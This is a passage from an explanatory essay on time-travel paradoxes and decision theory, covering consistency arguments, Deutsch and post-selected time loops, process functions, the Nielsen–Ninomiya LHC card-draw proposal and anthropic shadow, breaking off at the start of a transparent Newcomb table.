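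A small change produces a grandfather paradox. Suppose that on tick 2 the cell takes the opposite of its tick-3 state. If the cell has two live neighbours, no history obeys the rules, but with any other number exactly one does. The rules therefore exclude every starting position that would give the cell two live neighbours, so a loop between ticks 2 and 3 restricts what can happen on tick 1.

Yudkowsky points out that a computer couldn't work out such a universe from one moment to the next. It could instead list all 2⁴⁸ candidate histories, about 281 trillion, and discard those that break a rule. This leaves a list of permitted histories without probabilities. An ordinary causal graph can't represent this universe either, because the arrows in such a graph can't form a circle. A universe where travellers can change the past is easier to compute, since the program can save the world's state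 at each moment and reload it when somebody travels back.

### The coincidence argument

Paul Horwich argued in 1987 that even if time travel involves no contradiction, only a series of coincidences could prevent paradoxes if people often travelled into their own recent past. Suppose Earman's rocket normally malfunctions on one launch in 100. If engineers try to create the paradox ten times, all ten attempts must fail, which would ordinarily have a probability of 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. Huw Price agreed that the hypothesis of time travel can be made to imply something as improbable as we like, and both take this as evidence against the hypothesis.

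Sider defends Lewis, holding that even an apparently miraculous run of failures would be unremarkable and would not make the travellers any less free. Ismael's *Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument* (2003) explains why the failures need not be surprising. She imagines technicians launching 70 of Earman's rockets every minute, 16 hours a day, for 17 years, with something going wrong in each of the more than 400 million launches. Her unsuccessful attempts to reach her mother by telephone also all fail, for many unrelated reasons. Nobody finds this strange, because "unsuccessful" is part of how she picked them out. Similarly, an attempt that would defeat itself fails by definition.

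Ismael then makes the problem harder by adding a "hazard button" that, when down, stops the safety switch from preventing a launch. With the button down, the rocket can fire and its probe can arrive without any paradox, so nearly every launch goes well. With the button up, every launch goes wrong. This correlation looks like a real coincidence, because the button's position isn't a failure by definition and each malfunction has a causal history that has nothing to do with the button.

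She answers that the correlation has an ordinary explanation. If the button is up and the rocket fires, something must stop the probe from triggering the switch, since otherwise the rocket couldn't have fired. The launch is therefore evidence of a malfunction, much as a wet road is evidence of rain. The only difference is that the malfunction comes after the launch. *The Coincidences of Time Travel* also concludes that time travel involves nothing inexplicable, unless Horwich's argument relies on a faulty idea of explanation.

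This deals well with the charge that the failures would be inexplicable, but Price's point was about probability. Suppose a technician sets the button by tossing a coin. With the button down, any outcome is consistent. With it up, only the 1% of cases with a malfunction are. If the consistent histories keep their ordinary relative probabilities, then

P(button up | history is consistent) = (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1), or about 0.01.

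The coin would land "down" 99 times in 100, and there would be few malfunctions to explain. Ismael's long run of failures requires the technicians to be free to leave the button up. So consistency alone leaves open two possibilities: either the button is free and malfunctions become far too common, or malfunctions stay near their usual frequency and the coin is no longer fair.

Fernandes (2018), in *Freedom, self-prediction, and the possibility of time travel*, suggests that attempts to create a paradox might be rare. If Tim follows his evidence, he is certain that his grandfather survives, and nobody can reasonably deliberate about doing something while certain that they won't do it. A sensible time traveller would therefore not try, so there need not be a long run of failures. This helps with Tim's case but not with Earman's rockets, because rockets don't deliberate.

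Tim's situation is also awkward for CDT. Suppose he values the death at 100 and making an attempt at −10, and a marksman like him normally hits nine times in ten. If we consider only his aim and his rifle, an attempt is worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80. But Tim knows that he will miss, so under EDT it is worth −10. Gallow's rule, that we should hold fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice, doesn't settle which value CDT should give, because in a loop the grandfather's survival depends on what Tim does and is also a cause of Tim's being there. Fernandes would hold fixed whatever Tim has evidence for independently of his decision, including facts about the future. CDT then also gives −10. Fernandes (2021) argues more generally that time travel requires us to treat past and future more evenly when we evaluate counterfactuals.

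### Projects that should mysteriously fail

Wentworth's essay *Time Travel, AI and Transparent Newcomb* uses similar reasoning to make a prediction about optimisers. If the laws of physics allow time travel, something must prevent paradoxes, even if we don't know what it is. Wentworth proposes to condition on paradoxes not happening and ask what becomes more or less likely. Anything that would make time machines more likely should itself become less likely. A powerful optimiser might well seek a time machine as a means to its other goals, so attempts to build such an optimiser should mysteriously go wrong.

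The argument also works in reverse. If engineers design an optimiser that prevents others from building time machines, its construction should go surprisingly well. Physicists have made a related claim about a real particle collider.

Suppose a project has an even chance of success. If it fails, the chance of a paradox is 0.5 because of what other people may build. If it succeeds, that chance would rise to 0.9 with a dangerous design or fall to 0.01 with a protective one.

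| Design | Succeeds, no paradox | Fails, no paradox | Probability of success given no paradox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.30, or 0.17 |
| Protective | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.495 / 0.745, or 0.66 |

In general, conditioning multiplies the odds of success by

(1 − chance of paradox if the project succeeds) / (1 − chance of paradox if it fails).

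That is 1/5 for the dangerous design and nearly 2 for the protective one. The penalty has no limit, since the numerator can shrink to zero, but the bonus is limited by how dangerous the world already is. If failure left a 0.01 chance of a paradox, even a design that prevented every paradox would succeed only 50.3% of the time, while the dangerous design would succeed about 9% of the time.

Wentworth adds that optimisers in such a universe would generally try to destroy time machines, because optimisers that do so would have been more likely to come into existence.

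### From "no paradox" to a probability

The calculation is sound if we may condition the ordinary probabilities on there being no paradox, but commenters on the essay question that step. One points out that general relativity combined with mechanics can't represent a paradox, because no solution of the equations has, for example, a particle both present and absent at the same place and time.

If a paradox is a contradiction, its probability is zero and the probability of its absence is already one, so conditioning on its absence changes nothing. The figure of 0.9 must therefore mean something else, presumably the chance that ordinary events, left to themselves, would lead to a set-up that no consistent history could complete.

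Consistency excludes those histories, but it doesn't determine where their probability goes. Conditioning shares it among all the remaining histories in proportion to their old probabilities, which makes the project more likely to fail. But the project could instead keep its even chance of success, and a later failure, such as the time machine breaking down or Tim's gun jamming, would still prevent a paradox. In the same way, the rules of the altered grid exclude some starting positions but don't determine how probable the others are.

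Time travel also need not lead to paradox. A machine that people used only for consistent journeys would get no penalty, so the argument needs a reason to think that an optimiser with a time machine would tend to do self-defeating things. An intelligent optimiser might be better than Tim at avoiding them.

Wentworth's conclusion therefore requires a physical law that does the conditioning. Physicists have studied several ways a time loop might work, with different results.

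### Deutsch's fixed points

A closed timelike curve is a path that returns to its own past. Kurt Gödel showed in 1949 that general relativity allows such curves. Nobody has observed one, and Stephen Hawking conjectured that the laws of physics prevent them from forming.

In 1991, David Deutsch proposed that a system on such a curve must come out of the loop in the same state in which it went in, where the state may be a mixture of possibilities. Let 1 mean that the traveller is alive and 0 that she is not, and suppose that the loop always reverses this. If she comes out alive with probability p, she goes back in alive with probability 1 − p. The two must be equal, so

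p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/2.

Death in Damascus had a similar solution, where the man's leaning was stable only at even odds. In quantum terms, Deutsch's condition is

ρ = Tr_A[U(ρ ⊗ ρ_A)U†].

Here ρ is the state of the looping system and ρ_A is the state of whatever it meets from outside. U is their interaction, and Tr_A means ignoring the outside system afterwards. For systems with finitely many basic states, the equation always has at least one solution.

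Deutsch's traveller does kill her grandfather. *Closed timelike curves via post-selection* (Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues, 2010) objects that the part of the mixture that enters the loop alive comes out dead, and vice versa. The mixture as a whole stays the same, but no traveller in it keeps her state. Deutsch interpreted the parts as parallel worlds.

In *Time-Travel Paradox in a Bohmian Extension of Deutsch's Approach*, Nikitin (2026) assumes there is only one world and considers a particle that travels through a wormhole and meets its younger self. If the older particle appears on the right, it knocks the younger one to the left, so the younger one should reappear on the left. If the older particle appears on the left, it leaves the way clear, so the younger one goes right and should reappear on the right. Without quantum effects, neither history is consistent.

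A quantum particle can sometimes tunnel through a barrier. If it does so with probability P, Deutsch's condition puts the older particle on the right with probability

p = (1 − p) + P × p, so p = 1 / (2 − P).

For a tiny P, that is about one half. Nikitin then adds Bohmian mechanics, an interpretation of quantum theory in which a particle always has a definite position, and requires that position to be consistent too. The only single history he finds is one in which the particle tunnels, however small P is. He calls this the "banana peel mechanism", after the accidents that philosophers imagine happening to Tim.

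This is the version of Ismael's case in which the attempt goes ahead and the accident has to happen. The result depends on several approximations about the shape of the particle's wave. Nikitin also builds the wormhole routes into the model, so the journey always takes place, and the model can't be used to show that consistency would stop anyone from building the wormhole.

Deutsch's condition doesn't support Wentworth's prediction either. It adjusts only the state of what is inside the loop, not what arrives from outside. If engineers finish their project before any loop exists, its chance of success stays at one half, even if strange things happen to the time machine later.

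### Post-selected loops

Lloyd and colleagues' alternative does condition on consistency. It starts from quantum teleportation, in which Alice transfers the unknown state of a particle to Bob. They share a pair of entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked. Alice jointly measures the original particle and her half of the pair and tells Bob the result, and he adjusts his half accordingly. For one of the possible results he doesn't have to adjust anything, as if his particle already had the unknown state before she made the measurement. Ordinarily Alice can't choose the result, but in a post-selected loop the one that needs no adjustment always occurs, which would let a state travel into the past.

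The model therefore selects histories by how they end, as the Outcome Pump does. If the traveller's weapon worked perfectly, the grandfather paradox would have probability zero. But real weapons can misfire. If this one flips the traveller from alive to dead with probability sin²(θ/2) and misfires with probability cos²(θ/2), only the histories in which it misfires remain, so a weapon that ordinarily misfires once in 1,000 shots will misfire every time.

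Lloyd and colleagues tested this arithmetic with single photons. Each photon carried two quantum bits. Its polarisation stood for the traveller going forwards in time, and its path for the traveller going backwards. A crystal first entangled the two. A rotatable plate then acted as a "quantum gun" that could flip the polarisation, with θ setting its accuracy. Two further bits recorded the polarisation before and after the shot. At the end, the experimenters kept only the photons they detected in the original entangled state.

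If the two records differed, the photon had "killed" its earlier self. Among the photons that passed the final test, this happened with a probability of 0.01 ± 0.04, which is consistent with zero. Fewer photons passed the test as the gun became more accurate.

No photon went back in time. The experimenters discarded the runs that didn't fit, so the result confirms that the set-up followed the quantum predictions but provides no evidence that an actual time loop would remove those runs by itself. Lloyd and colleagues say nobody has seen any sign of such loops in nature.

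An optimiser would have good reason to want a time machine. It could guess the answer to a problem at random and arrange things so that a wrong guess would lead to a contradiction. Lloyd and colleagues note that post-selected loops could efficiently solve NP-complete problems, a large class of puzzles whose answers are easy to check but which nobody knows how to solve quickly.

This model also allows the influence on earlier events that Wentworth's argument needs. In *Problems with modelling closed timelike curves as post-selected teleportation*, Ralph (2011) imagines that Alice keeps one of two entangled particles and Bob takes the other. Bob later builds a time machine, decides whether to make a certain change to his particle, and sends it through. In the post-selected model, Alice's particle reflects his decision even before the time machine exists, so Bob can send messages to a time before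 the loop. Ralph counts this against the model and notes that Deutsch's model confines such effects to the period of the loop.

Ralph also argues that Bob could read a proof in a book and send it back in time to Alice, who then publishes it in that same book, so that nobody ever thinks of the proof. Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues (2011), in *A reply to "Problems with modelling closed timelike curves as post-selected teleportation"*, answer that Ralph left out the physical process by which Bob reads the book. In the two versions of that process they examine, either the whole sequence has probability zero or the loop can carry only one fixed message, so it could not carry an arbitrary proof. They do not dispute that Bob can send a signal into the past. A project that fails because of a time machine it would have built later needs the same kind of influence on the past.

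### Loops that leave everyone free

In *Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent*, Dourdent, Simonov and colleagues (2026) object that both models avoid paradox by giving up either the "no new physics" principle or people's freedom to do what they like in their own laboratories. The coin that keeps landing "down" is an example of lost freedom.

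Process functions avoid both problems. Several people each receive one message from their surroundings, do whatever they like with it, and send one message out. The process function is the rule by which the messages they send determine the messages they receive. It is consistent only if there is exactly one possible history for every combination of things the people might do. This rules out grandfather paradoxes, where no history is possible, and "bootstrap" paradoxes, like the proof without an author, where more than one is possible.

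With one person, there is sure to be exactly one consistent history, whatever she does, only if what she receives doesn't depend on what she sends. If she received the opposite of her own message, passing it on unchanged would be contradictory, and reversing it would allow two histories. With two people, the same requirement means that one of them can always count as acting first. With three, it can be met even when none of them can count as acting first.

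In a simple ring, the first person receives the third's message, the second receives the first's, and the third receives the second's. In the Lugano process, each of these links works only if the person not involved in it sends 0. For example, the first person receives 1 only if the third sends 1 and the second sends 0.

| What the three people do | Possible messages sent in the ring | Possible messages sent in the Lugano process |
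|---|---|---|
| All pass on what they receive | 000 or 111 | 000 |
| The first reverses it, the others pass it on | none | 110 |
| All reverse it | none | 111 |

In the Lugano process, what each of three people receives depends on the messages the other two send, so nobody comes first. Yet whatever they decide, there is exactly one consistent history, and no one's equipment has to break down.

In *What makes a causal loop consistent?*, Dourdent, Leitherer and colleagues (2026) show that such a process is consistent if and only if no group of people can form a closed loop of signals. This allows the Lugano process, because its links never all work at once. They also give a test that doesn't require checking everything the people might do. It uses a list of every combination of messages sent, along with what each person would then receive. The process is consistent if, for every pair of entries,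 at least one person receives the same message in both but sends different ones. No single plan could make that person do both, so two histories can never be possible together. Of the rules for three people with one-bit messages, 744 pass, and in 64 of those nobody comes first.

Nobody knows which physical systems, if any, could produce these loops without post-selection. If these were the only loops in nature, Wentworth's project would still have an even chance of success. Nobody could build a rocket that worked as Earman described, because his rocket signals to its own past. An optimiser could use the permitted loops however it liked without risking a paradox, and no earlier event would have to go wrong.

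### A past that keeps changing

Jackson (2025), in *Where Are All The Tourists From 3025?*, reaches a conclusion similar to Wentworth's by dropping the requirement of self-consistency. He starts from a party that Hawking held for time travellers in 2009. Hawking announced it only afterwards, and nobody came. Jackson assumes that time machines are possible and that their users can change the past, with each change creating a new timeline.

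He describes a timeline only by the number of time machines that anyone ever builds in it. A change to the past moves history to a timeline with one machine more or one fewer, at equal rates. If there are j machines, each of these rates is

β × j / (2(j + 1)),

where β is a positive constant. The more machines there are, the faster history changes. If there are none, the rate is zero, because nobody is left to change anything. With an upper limit on the number of machines, the chain is certain to reach zero eventually, and then it stays there. Jackson argues that people who don't travel would notice none of the changes and would experience only the final timeline. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven had proposed the same conclusion informally.

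Even if the rates were unequal and changes usually added machines, the number of machines would eventually fall to zero as long as it had an upper limit, though this could take far longer. Without the limit, the number might grow for ever. Jackson also acknowledges that the machines may not keep working long enough for history to settle. The model does not condition on the absence of paradoxes. History settles on a timeline without time machines because only such timelines last, and projects to build time machines fail no matter what anyone intended to do with them.

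### Does the design cause the luck?

Suppose post-selection is a law of nature and Wentworth's figures hold. An engineer must choose between the two designs. She values success at 100 with the dangerous design and 80 with the protective one, and failure at 0 with either. Under EDT, the dangerous design scores about 0.17 × 100 = 17 and the protective one about 0.66 × 80 = 53, so she should choose the protective design.

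For CDT, it depends on what she holds fixed. Whether the project succeeds is a matter of luck, such as whether a key component fails. If the component's condition is causally independent of her design, she should use the same probability of good luck, f, for both:

U(dangerous) = 100 × f

U(protective) = 80 × f.

The dangerous design then beats the protective one for any f above zero, as two-boxing beats one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If she is sure she will pick the protective design, she sets f at 0.66 and still regrets not picking the dangerous one.

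There is a case for treating the luck as independent of the design. The component has its own causal history, and selection can produce correlations without causation. If a hospital admits only people with a broken leg or pneumonia, the two will be correlated among its patients, although neither causes the other. Here, design and luck both affect whether there is a paradox, so keeping only the histories without a paradox makes design and luck correlated.

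But the hospital selects its patients from a larger population, and we can check that the two conditions are unrelated among everyone else. If post-selection is a law, there is no larger population of histories to check. To keep the luck fixed while switching designs, the engineer may have to imagine a history that the law forbids. Ralph's example also counts against independence. Bob is free to change his particle or not, and Alice's earlier result varies with his decision. If intervening on one event reliably changes an earlier one, the order alone gives a causal decision theorist little reason to deny that the earlier event is an effect. CDT could then use 0.17 and 0.66 and would agree with EDT.

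FDT faces the same question as CDT, since nobody has predicted or copied the engineer's reasoning.

The engineer is less clearly free than Bob is. Suppose that, without any loop, she would be equally likely to choose either design. The dangerous design avoids a paradox with probability 0.30 and the protective one with probability 0.745. Post-selection therefore lowers her probability of choosing the dangerous design from 50% to 0.30/1.045, or about 29%. The law that changes her luck also changes the probability of her choice, so her choice isn't a clean intervention by Woodward's standard. CDT may count the better luck as an effect of her design only if the physics would still produce that luck when something outside the post-selection determined the design. The absence of paradoxes can't establish this, and in Deutsch's model or with process functions her luck doesn't change.

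## The Large Hadron Collider: the claim that the future was stopping it

Wentworth predicted that projects likely to lead to time machines should mysteriously fail. Two physicists made a similar prediction about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine that smashes protons together in a tunnel near Geneva. The European laboratory CERN built it partly to produce the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in 1964 but nobody had seen. In *Search for Effect of Influence from Future in Large Hadron Collider*, Nielsen and Ninomiya (2007) suggested that histories containing many Higgs particles might be so improbable that something would stop the collider before it could make them. They also proposed a test in which CERN would draw a card and close the collider if the card carried that instruction.

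### Weighing whole histories

In Richard Feynman's version of quantum mechanics, every path a system might take has a number called its action. The action is normally a real number, which gives all paths the same weight. Nielsen and Ninomiya add an imaginary part, S_I, which makes some histories of the universe more probable than others:

P(history) is proportional to e^(−2 × S_I).

S_I adds up contributions from all times, including the future, so the probability of an event today depends on what it would lead to. For a collider that would make N Higgs particles, the model gives roughly

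P(history with the collider) / P(history without it) = C^N,

where C is a constant. They assume that C is less than 1, because otherwise nature would probably be full of Higgs particles.

Suppose C is one part in a million below 1 and the collider would make 10 million Higgs particles. Then C^N is about 1/22,000. If the collider would ordinarily work with probability 0.99, the odds change from 99 to 1 in favour of its working to about 220 to 1 against. An Outcome Pump would have the same effect if each Higgs particle slightly raised the chance of a reset.

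Such a law ought to produce strange luck elsewhere. Nielsen and Ninomiya answer that light particles, and slow, long-lived ones, make no contribution that varies between histories. That exemption doesn't cover the ISR, an earlier CERN machine that stored fast protons for long periods without any unusual bad luck. They admit that the ISR would have falsified the model, and to save it they assume that magnetic monopoles exist, though nobody has observed one. None of these exemptions applies to the Higgs, because it is a new kind of particle. The model is therefore consistent with earlier experiments partly because they adjusted it to be.

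Nielsen and Ninomiya (2008), in *Test of Effect from Future in Large Hadron Collider; A Proposal*, also recognise that events can look as if something in the future caused them when it didn't. They give the example of people converging on a hall before a concert. The people come because the organisers imagined the concert and announced it beforehand, just as a forecast causes the heating to come on before a frost.

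### The cancelled collider in Texas

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) would have made Higgs particles in large numbers, but the US Congress cancelled it in 1993, after workers had dug about a quarter of the tunnel. Nielsen and Ninomiya call the cancellation "weak experimental evidence" for their model. They even consider whether influence from the future also brought about the collapse of the Soviet Union, which may have weakened the case for the project.

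The more often such projects fail anyway, the weaker the evidence is. If an expensive project has a one-in-five chance of cancellation, seeing it cancelled can multiply the odds that the model is true by five at most. *Is the LHC doomed by signals from the future?* (2009), a physics blog post, quotes the physicist Sean Carroll, who gave the model a probability of less than one in a million, and five times that is still very small. The model also did not predict the cancellation, because Nielsen and Ninomiya proposed the model afterwards.

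They use the SSC to estimate how many Higgs particles it takes to bring bad luck. The number must be below what the SSC would have made and above what the Tevatron, a smaller American collider, made while running normally. They assume that every order of magnitude in between is equally likely. In a later paper, they put the chance of the LHC being stopped at two-thirds if the model is right.

### The card draw

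Most cards in the proposed pack would read "use LHC freely". A few would limit the beam energy or the collision rate, and one might require CERN to shut down the machine.

Nielsen and Ninomiya base the odds of drawing a "close" card on the standard physicists use for announcing a new particle. A signal strong enough to meet that standard appears by chance about once in 2 million times at any one mass. Physicists might search at ten different masses, so they in effect accept a one-in-200,000 risk of a false discovery. At those odds, the draw would cost CERN an average of 17,000 Swiss francs, since the machine is worth 3.3 billion. Later versions make the card rarer, at about one in a million or less.

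Let p be the probability of the "close" card and a the probability of an ordinary failure. If the model is right and the collider can't run, one or the other must happen, and Nielsen and Ninomiya assume that they keep their ordinary relative odds:

P(card | model right) = p / (a + p).

They would prefer the card because an accident might kill people or bankrupt CERN. They suggest that if losing the collider counts as a loss of 1, losing it through an accident might count as a loss of 11.

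Nielsen and Ninomiya (2009), in *Card game restriction in LHC can only be successful!*, argue that CERN would be pleased with either result. A card allowing normal operation would almost rule out their theory at almost no cost. A card restricting the collider would reveal that the future affects the past, a greater discovery than the Higgs. They concede a small chance that the theory is false and a restriction comes up by luck, in which case CERN would lose part of its machine and believe a falsehood.

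The argument works only if ordinary failures are extremely rare. Suppose a, the chance of an accident, is 1% and p, the chance of drawing the "close" card, is one in 200,000. Even if the model is right, the "close" card comes up only about once in 2,000 draws, because an accident is much more likely. An ordinary card is therefore almost no evidence against the model. If the collider then ran successfully, that would count against it.

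A "close" card would also be less convincing than it looks. The card is about 100 times as probable if the model is right as if it is wrong, so drawing it would raise a one-in-a-million probability that the model is right to about one in 10,000. In general, the card multiplies the model's odds by 1/(a + p), so it can make the model likely only if the model was already more probable than all ordinary kinds of failure combined. *Is the LHC doomed by signals from the future?* reaches the same conclusion and argues that the test is impossible even in principle.

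If everyone knew a, an accident would be as good evidence as the card, because it would multiply the odds by the same factor. Nielsen and Ninomiya's better argument for the draw is that nobody knows a, while the odds of drawing a card are known. Suppose the best guess for a is one in 1,000 but could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way. If that uncertainty follows a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, the average probability is about one in 70, so an accident is less surprising than the best guess suggests.

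Silagadze (2010), in *LHC card games*, objects that nothing in the model makes closure by card more probable than terrorists blowing up the collider, which would be an even surer way to stop it from ever making a Higgs particle. He is right that S_I does not make gentle methods more likely. Only the ordinary probabilities can make the card more likely, so p has to be at least comparable to a, and CERN would have to accept a risk from the card as large as all its other risks combined.

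Silagadze also suggests a way to keep the model even if the collider works. If every possible history happens in some universe, the collider works in a few of them, and ours might be one. But the same argument could be used to defend any theory about probabilities against any evidence. He credits the model with a prediction that could fail, which is that the LHC would never make Higgs particles in large numbers.

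### Repeated draws

CERN might also ignore the card. Stewart (2007), in *An iterated search for influence from the future*, expects physicists who drew "close" to decide that they hadn't meant it. The collider would then make its Higgs particles anyway, so the model would not make that card any more likely to be drawn. He therefore considers a milder game, in which a new draw each week decides whether the collider runs that week.

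In his example, each week of running multiplies a history's weight by 0.9. The collider would ordinarily have a fatal accident about once per century of running, and a social breakdown, such as a war between CERN's member states, would stop the project about once a century.

| Share of cards that allow a run | Expected time until something ends the game | Chance that it is a social breakdown |
|---|---|---|
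| None | 5,000 weeks | 100% |
| 4% | 238 weeks | 96% |
| All | 10 weeks | 50% |

A collider that seldom runs has few opportunities for an accident, so the bad luck is more likely to affect the rest of society.

The cards would show almost no effect. If half of them allow a run, the game lasts about 20 weeks and the expected surplus of "don't run" cards is a third of a card, while ordinary chance would typically shift the count by about two. Stewart proves that the expected surplus is always less than one card, however the pack is mixed. A "don't run" card prevents only one week's Higgs particles, but a war or an explosion prevents all the later ones, so the probability lost by the weeks of running goes to the disasters. He calls this "statistical cosmic censorship". The influence would be strongest on events whose ordinary probability nobody knows, and too weak to detect in the card draws,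 the only process with agreed odds.

### Should CERN have agreed?

Suppose CERN's directors give the model a probability r of being right, and return to the single draw. They care only about the costs of 1 for a closure by card and 11 for an accident. If they follow EDT, they condition on agreeing to the draw. Agreeing adds an expected cost of about p if the model is wrong. If it is right, there is a probability of p/(a + p) that a card replaces an accident, which saves 10. They should agree if

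10 × r × p / (a + p) > p, which means 10 × r > a + p.

With a at 1% and a very small p, agreeing to play is worthwhile only if r is above about 0.1%, so directors who share Carroll's opinion of the model should refuse. If they give the model a probability of 1% and p is also 1%, agreeing saves 4% of the collider's value on average, or about 130 million francs. Nielsen and Ninomiya make essentially the same calculation and conclude that refusing to play would be unethical if r is high enough.

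CDT's answer depends on which of two descriptions of the model is correct. Nielsen and Ninomiya often call the effect backward causation. If the directors' choice really causes an earlier accident to be less likely, CDT uses the same numbers as EDT. But they also say the model describes the universe's initial conditions, which would then be a common cause of the directors' choice, any fault in the magnets and the order of the cards. In that case, if someone has already shuffled the pack, CDT should hold the fault and the cards fixed.

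| What is already settled | Cost if they draw | Cost if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal fault, ordinary card on top | 11 | 11 |
| No fault, "close" card on top | 1 | 0 |
| No fault, ordinary card on top | 0 | 0 |
| Fatal fault, "close" card on top | 1 | 11 |

Only the last row favours drawing, and it requires two coincidences. With r and a both at 1%, CDT recommends refusing, whichever choice the directors expect to make. The evidentialist will object to the second row because, if the model is right, no actual history contains both a sound collider and a refusal to draw.

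If r is above about 8%, CDT's advice becomes unstable, as in Death in Damascus. Directors who are sure they will refuse should think a fault quite likely, which makes drawing look better. If they are sure they will draw, they should think a "close" card more likely and a fault less likely, which makes refusing look better. The directors again face the same question under FDT as under CDT.

Silagadze retells a story by the philosopher Michael Dummett. The young men of a tribe travel for two days, hunt lions for two days and spend two days coming home. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt ends on the fourth. Dummett argued that evidence alone might not persuade him to stop after the fourth day. Directors who drew a card to make it less likely that a fault already existed would be doing something similar.

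### Thirteen failures

In 2008, contributors to what is now the forum LessWrong discussed another reason why the collider might seem to keep breaking. Some people feared that it would destroy the Earth, for example by creating a black hole. If they were right, anyone still alive would only ever have seen it fail. A long run of failures might then be evidence that the collider was deadly.

Suppose the odds are a billion to one against a deadly collider, and a safe one fails on one attempt in five. If survivors of a deadly collider are certain to have seen a failure, each failure is five times as probable with a deadly collider as with a safe one, and multiplies the odds by five. Even odds require

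5^n = 1,000,000,000, so n = 9 / log₁₀(5), or about 12.9.

After 12 failures the odds are still about 4 to 1 against a deadly collider. After 13 they are 1.2 to 1 in favour.

The weakness of this argument is that, unlike Nielsen and Ninomiya's model, it doesn't claim that anything makes failures more frequent. A contributor to *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, a follow-up thread, remarks that being a bomb doesn't make a device less likely to explode. Likewise, a deadly collider has the same magnets as a safe one, so it also fails one time in five.

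Suppose there are ten worlds with a safe collider and ten with a deadly one, each collider is tried once, and two of each kind fail. Someone who has seen a failure is equally likely to be in either kind of world, so the failure is not evidence for either kind. She can reach the same result in two steps. There are survivors in all ten safe worlds but only two deadly ones, so her survival favours a safe collider by 5 to 1. Given that she survived, a failure favours a deadly one by 5 to 1. The two steps cancel, and the 13-failure calculation includes only the second.

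A defender of the calculation has to deny that survival is evidence at all, perhaps because nobody could observe the alternative. Another contributor to the thread points out that if learning she survived doesn't change the probability that the machine is dangerous, then by Bayes' rule learning that it is dangerous shouldn't change her probability of surviving, so she has no reason to fear it.

The discussion also raised the idea of keeping a deadly collider ready and firing it only after a terrorist attack, so that all survivors would be in a world without an attack. This treats the collider as an Outcome Pump. But it would kill everyone in the worlds where an attack had happened and do nothing for the others, which would have had no attack anyway.

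### Does survival hide risk?

The same question arises for volcanoes and asteroids. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that the historical record makes potentially deadly events look rarer than they are, because nobody can find their own species' extinction in the record. They called this effect the anthropic shadow. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that the effect makes no difference to estimates of risk.

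He considers a planet where a supervolcano erupts before each generation with an unknown probability, and life survives each eruption with probability 0.1. If the true rate is 1/2, surviving generations should find a rate in their records of about

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11.

This is 5.5 times too low, as Ćirković and colleagues said. But people who find a rate of 1/11 shouldn't necessarily multiply it by 5.5, because they would probably not be there if the true rate were 1/2. The chance that 11 generations survive with exactly one eruption is about 0.0005 if the rate is 1/2, and 0.039 if it is 1/11. The record is therefore about 72 times as likely at the lower rate. The deadliness of eruptions doesn't affect this ratio, because the chance of surviving one is a factor in both figures and cancels.

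Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's records and whose existence never depended on volcanoes. She could have found a dead planet, but she finds the same record as the people on Earth and should draw the same conclusion. In a case of survivorship bias, by contrast, a researcher who seeks out people aged 100 learns little about their diet from their survival, because he would have found such people anyway. If he had picked them at random when they were young, their survival would be good evidence about their diet.

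The argument assumes that people should match their expectations to known chances, even when those chances affect how many people will ever exist. Thomas expects this premise to be controversial, and it conflicts with some theories of how to reason about one's own existence. An earlier post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also argues against correcting for the effect, but its stated confidence is "extremely uncertain".

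### What the collider did

CERN first sent beams around the LHC on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, an electrical connection between two magnets failed, helium escaped, and the damage stopped the machine for more than a year. Nielsen and Ninomiya's 2009 paper lists a poor connection between superconducting cables among the small accidents that might together cause a failure. But beams circulated again in November 2009, without a card draw, and high-energy collisions began in March 2010. On 4 July 2012, the ATLAS and CMS detector teams announced a new particle. Later measurements confirmed that it was a Higgs boson, and the LHC has since made millions of them.

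The LHC's success refutes the prediction that such machines can't run. If each Higgs particle made a history even one part in a million less probable, that success would have been extraordinarily unlikely. A weaker effect could still exist. Nielsen and Ninomiya themselves estimated that the LHC had a one-in-three chance of running if their model was right, so its success only lowers the odds of the model by a factor of about three. But to keep their explanation of the SSC's cancellation, they would now need the bad luck to begin somewhere between the number of Higgs particles the LHC has made and the number the SSC would have made.

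The result doesn't rule out a history's probability depending on its future in some other way. Post-selected time loops, for example, would not have stopped the LHC, which sends nothing into the past.

One successful run tests the survival argument better than any number of failures, because nobody could observe a run that killed everyone at once. A slower disaster, such as a small black hole growing inside the Earth, would leave people alive for a while, so the case against it has to come from physics. Scientific American's *Revisiting Doomsday at the LHC* reports three safety assessments before CERN turned the machine on. Cosmic rays have always struck the Earth with at least as much energy, and this is often given as evidence that the collider is safe. The argument is incomplete, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the planet, while one made in the collider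 could be slow enough to stay. Physicists therefore also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such black holes and still exist.

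## Transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker: choices that decide whether the situation arises

Anyone who lives to see a deadly collider fail does so by luck. In some puzzles about prediction, what a person sees depends instead on how she would respond to seeing it. Gary Drescher turned Newcomb's problem into such a puzzle in 2006 by making both boxes transparent. The player can see that the small box holds $1,000 and whether the large box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the large one.

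### Which disposition earns the million

The predictor has only one act to foresee when the large box is opaque, but a player who can see inside it might act differently depending on whether it is full or empty, so the rules have to specify which response the predictor goes by. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, she fills the large box if and only if she expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full, regardless of what the player would do on seeing the large box empty.

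Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives a simpler rule. Under it, a demon fills the box if she predicts that the player will take only that box. The two rules differ for players whose choice depends on what they see. The table shows the results if the predictor is never wrong.

| If the large box is full, she takes | If it is empty, she takes | Winnings under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule | Winnings under Schwarz's rule |
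|---|---|---|---|
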